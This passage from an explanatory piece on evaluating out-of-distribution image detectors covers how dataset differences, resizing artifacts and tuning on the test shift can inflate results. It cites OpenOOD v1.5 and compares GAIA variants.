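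Differences between datasets cause the opposite error and make detectors look too good. Handwritten digits are white on black, so a count of coloured pixels would separate them from CIFAR-10 without any network. More subtly, shrinking large photographs of scenes to CIFAR's 32 by 32 pixels can leave them smoother or sharper than CIFAR's own images, and a detector may then respond to the resizing. Testers can check for this by running a baseline that measures only sharpness, or by resizing normal and OOD images in the same way from originals of similar size.

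Taking both groups from one source avoids most of these differences. A tester can train on some classes of a dataset and use the rest as OOD, much as the audit did with its missing classes. *OpenOOD v1.5* calls such tests suitable for near-OOD detection but argues that they represent real use less well because they leave fewer classes in each group. Its near-OOD groups instead include at least one separate dataset from the same source as the normal images, such as CIFAR-100 for CIFAR-10.

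Tuning a detector on the same kind of shift used to test it also inflates results, as with the detector of Lee and colleagues and the best score of Igoe and colleagues. *OpenOOD v1.5* keeps the OOD images for training, validation and testing separate, which its first version did not. Even a method without adjustable settings can require a similar choice between versions. GAIA-Z did better on CIFAR-10 and GAIA-A did better on ImageNet, but GAIA-Z missed 11% of the texture images in the ImageNet tests, while GAIA-A missed 40%. A user who doesn't know what kind of OOD image to expect can't choose between the two versions from these results.
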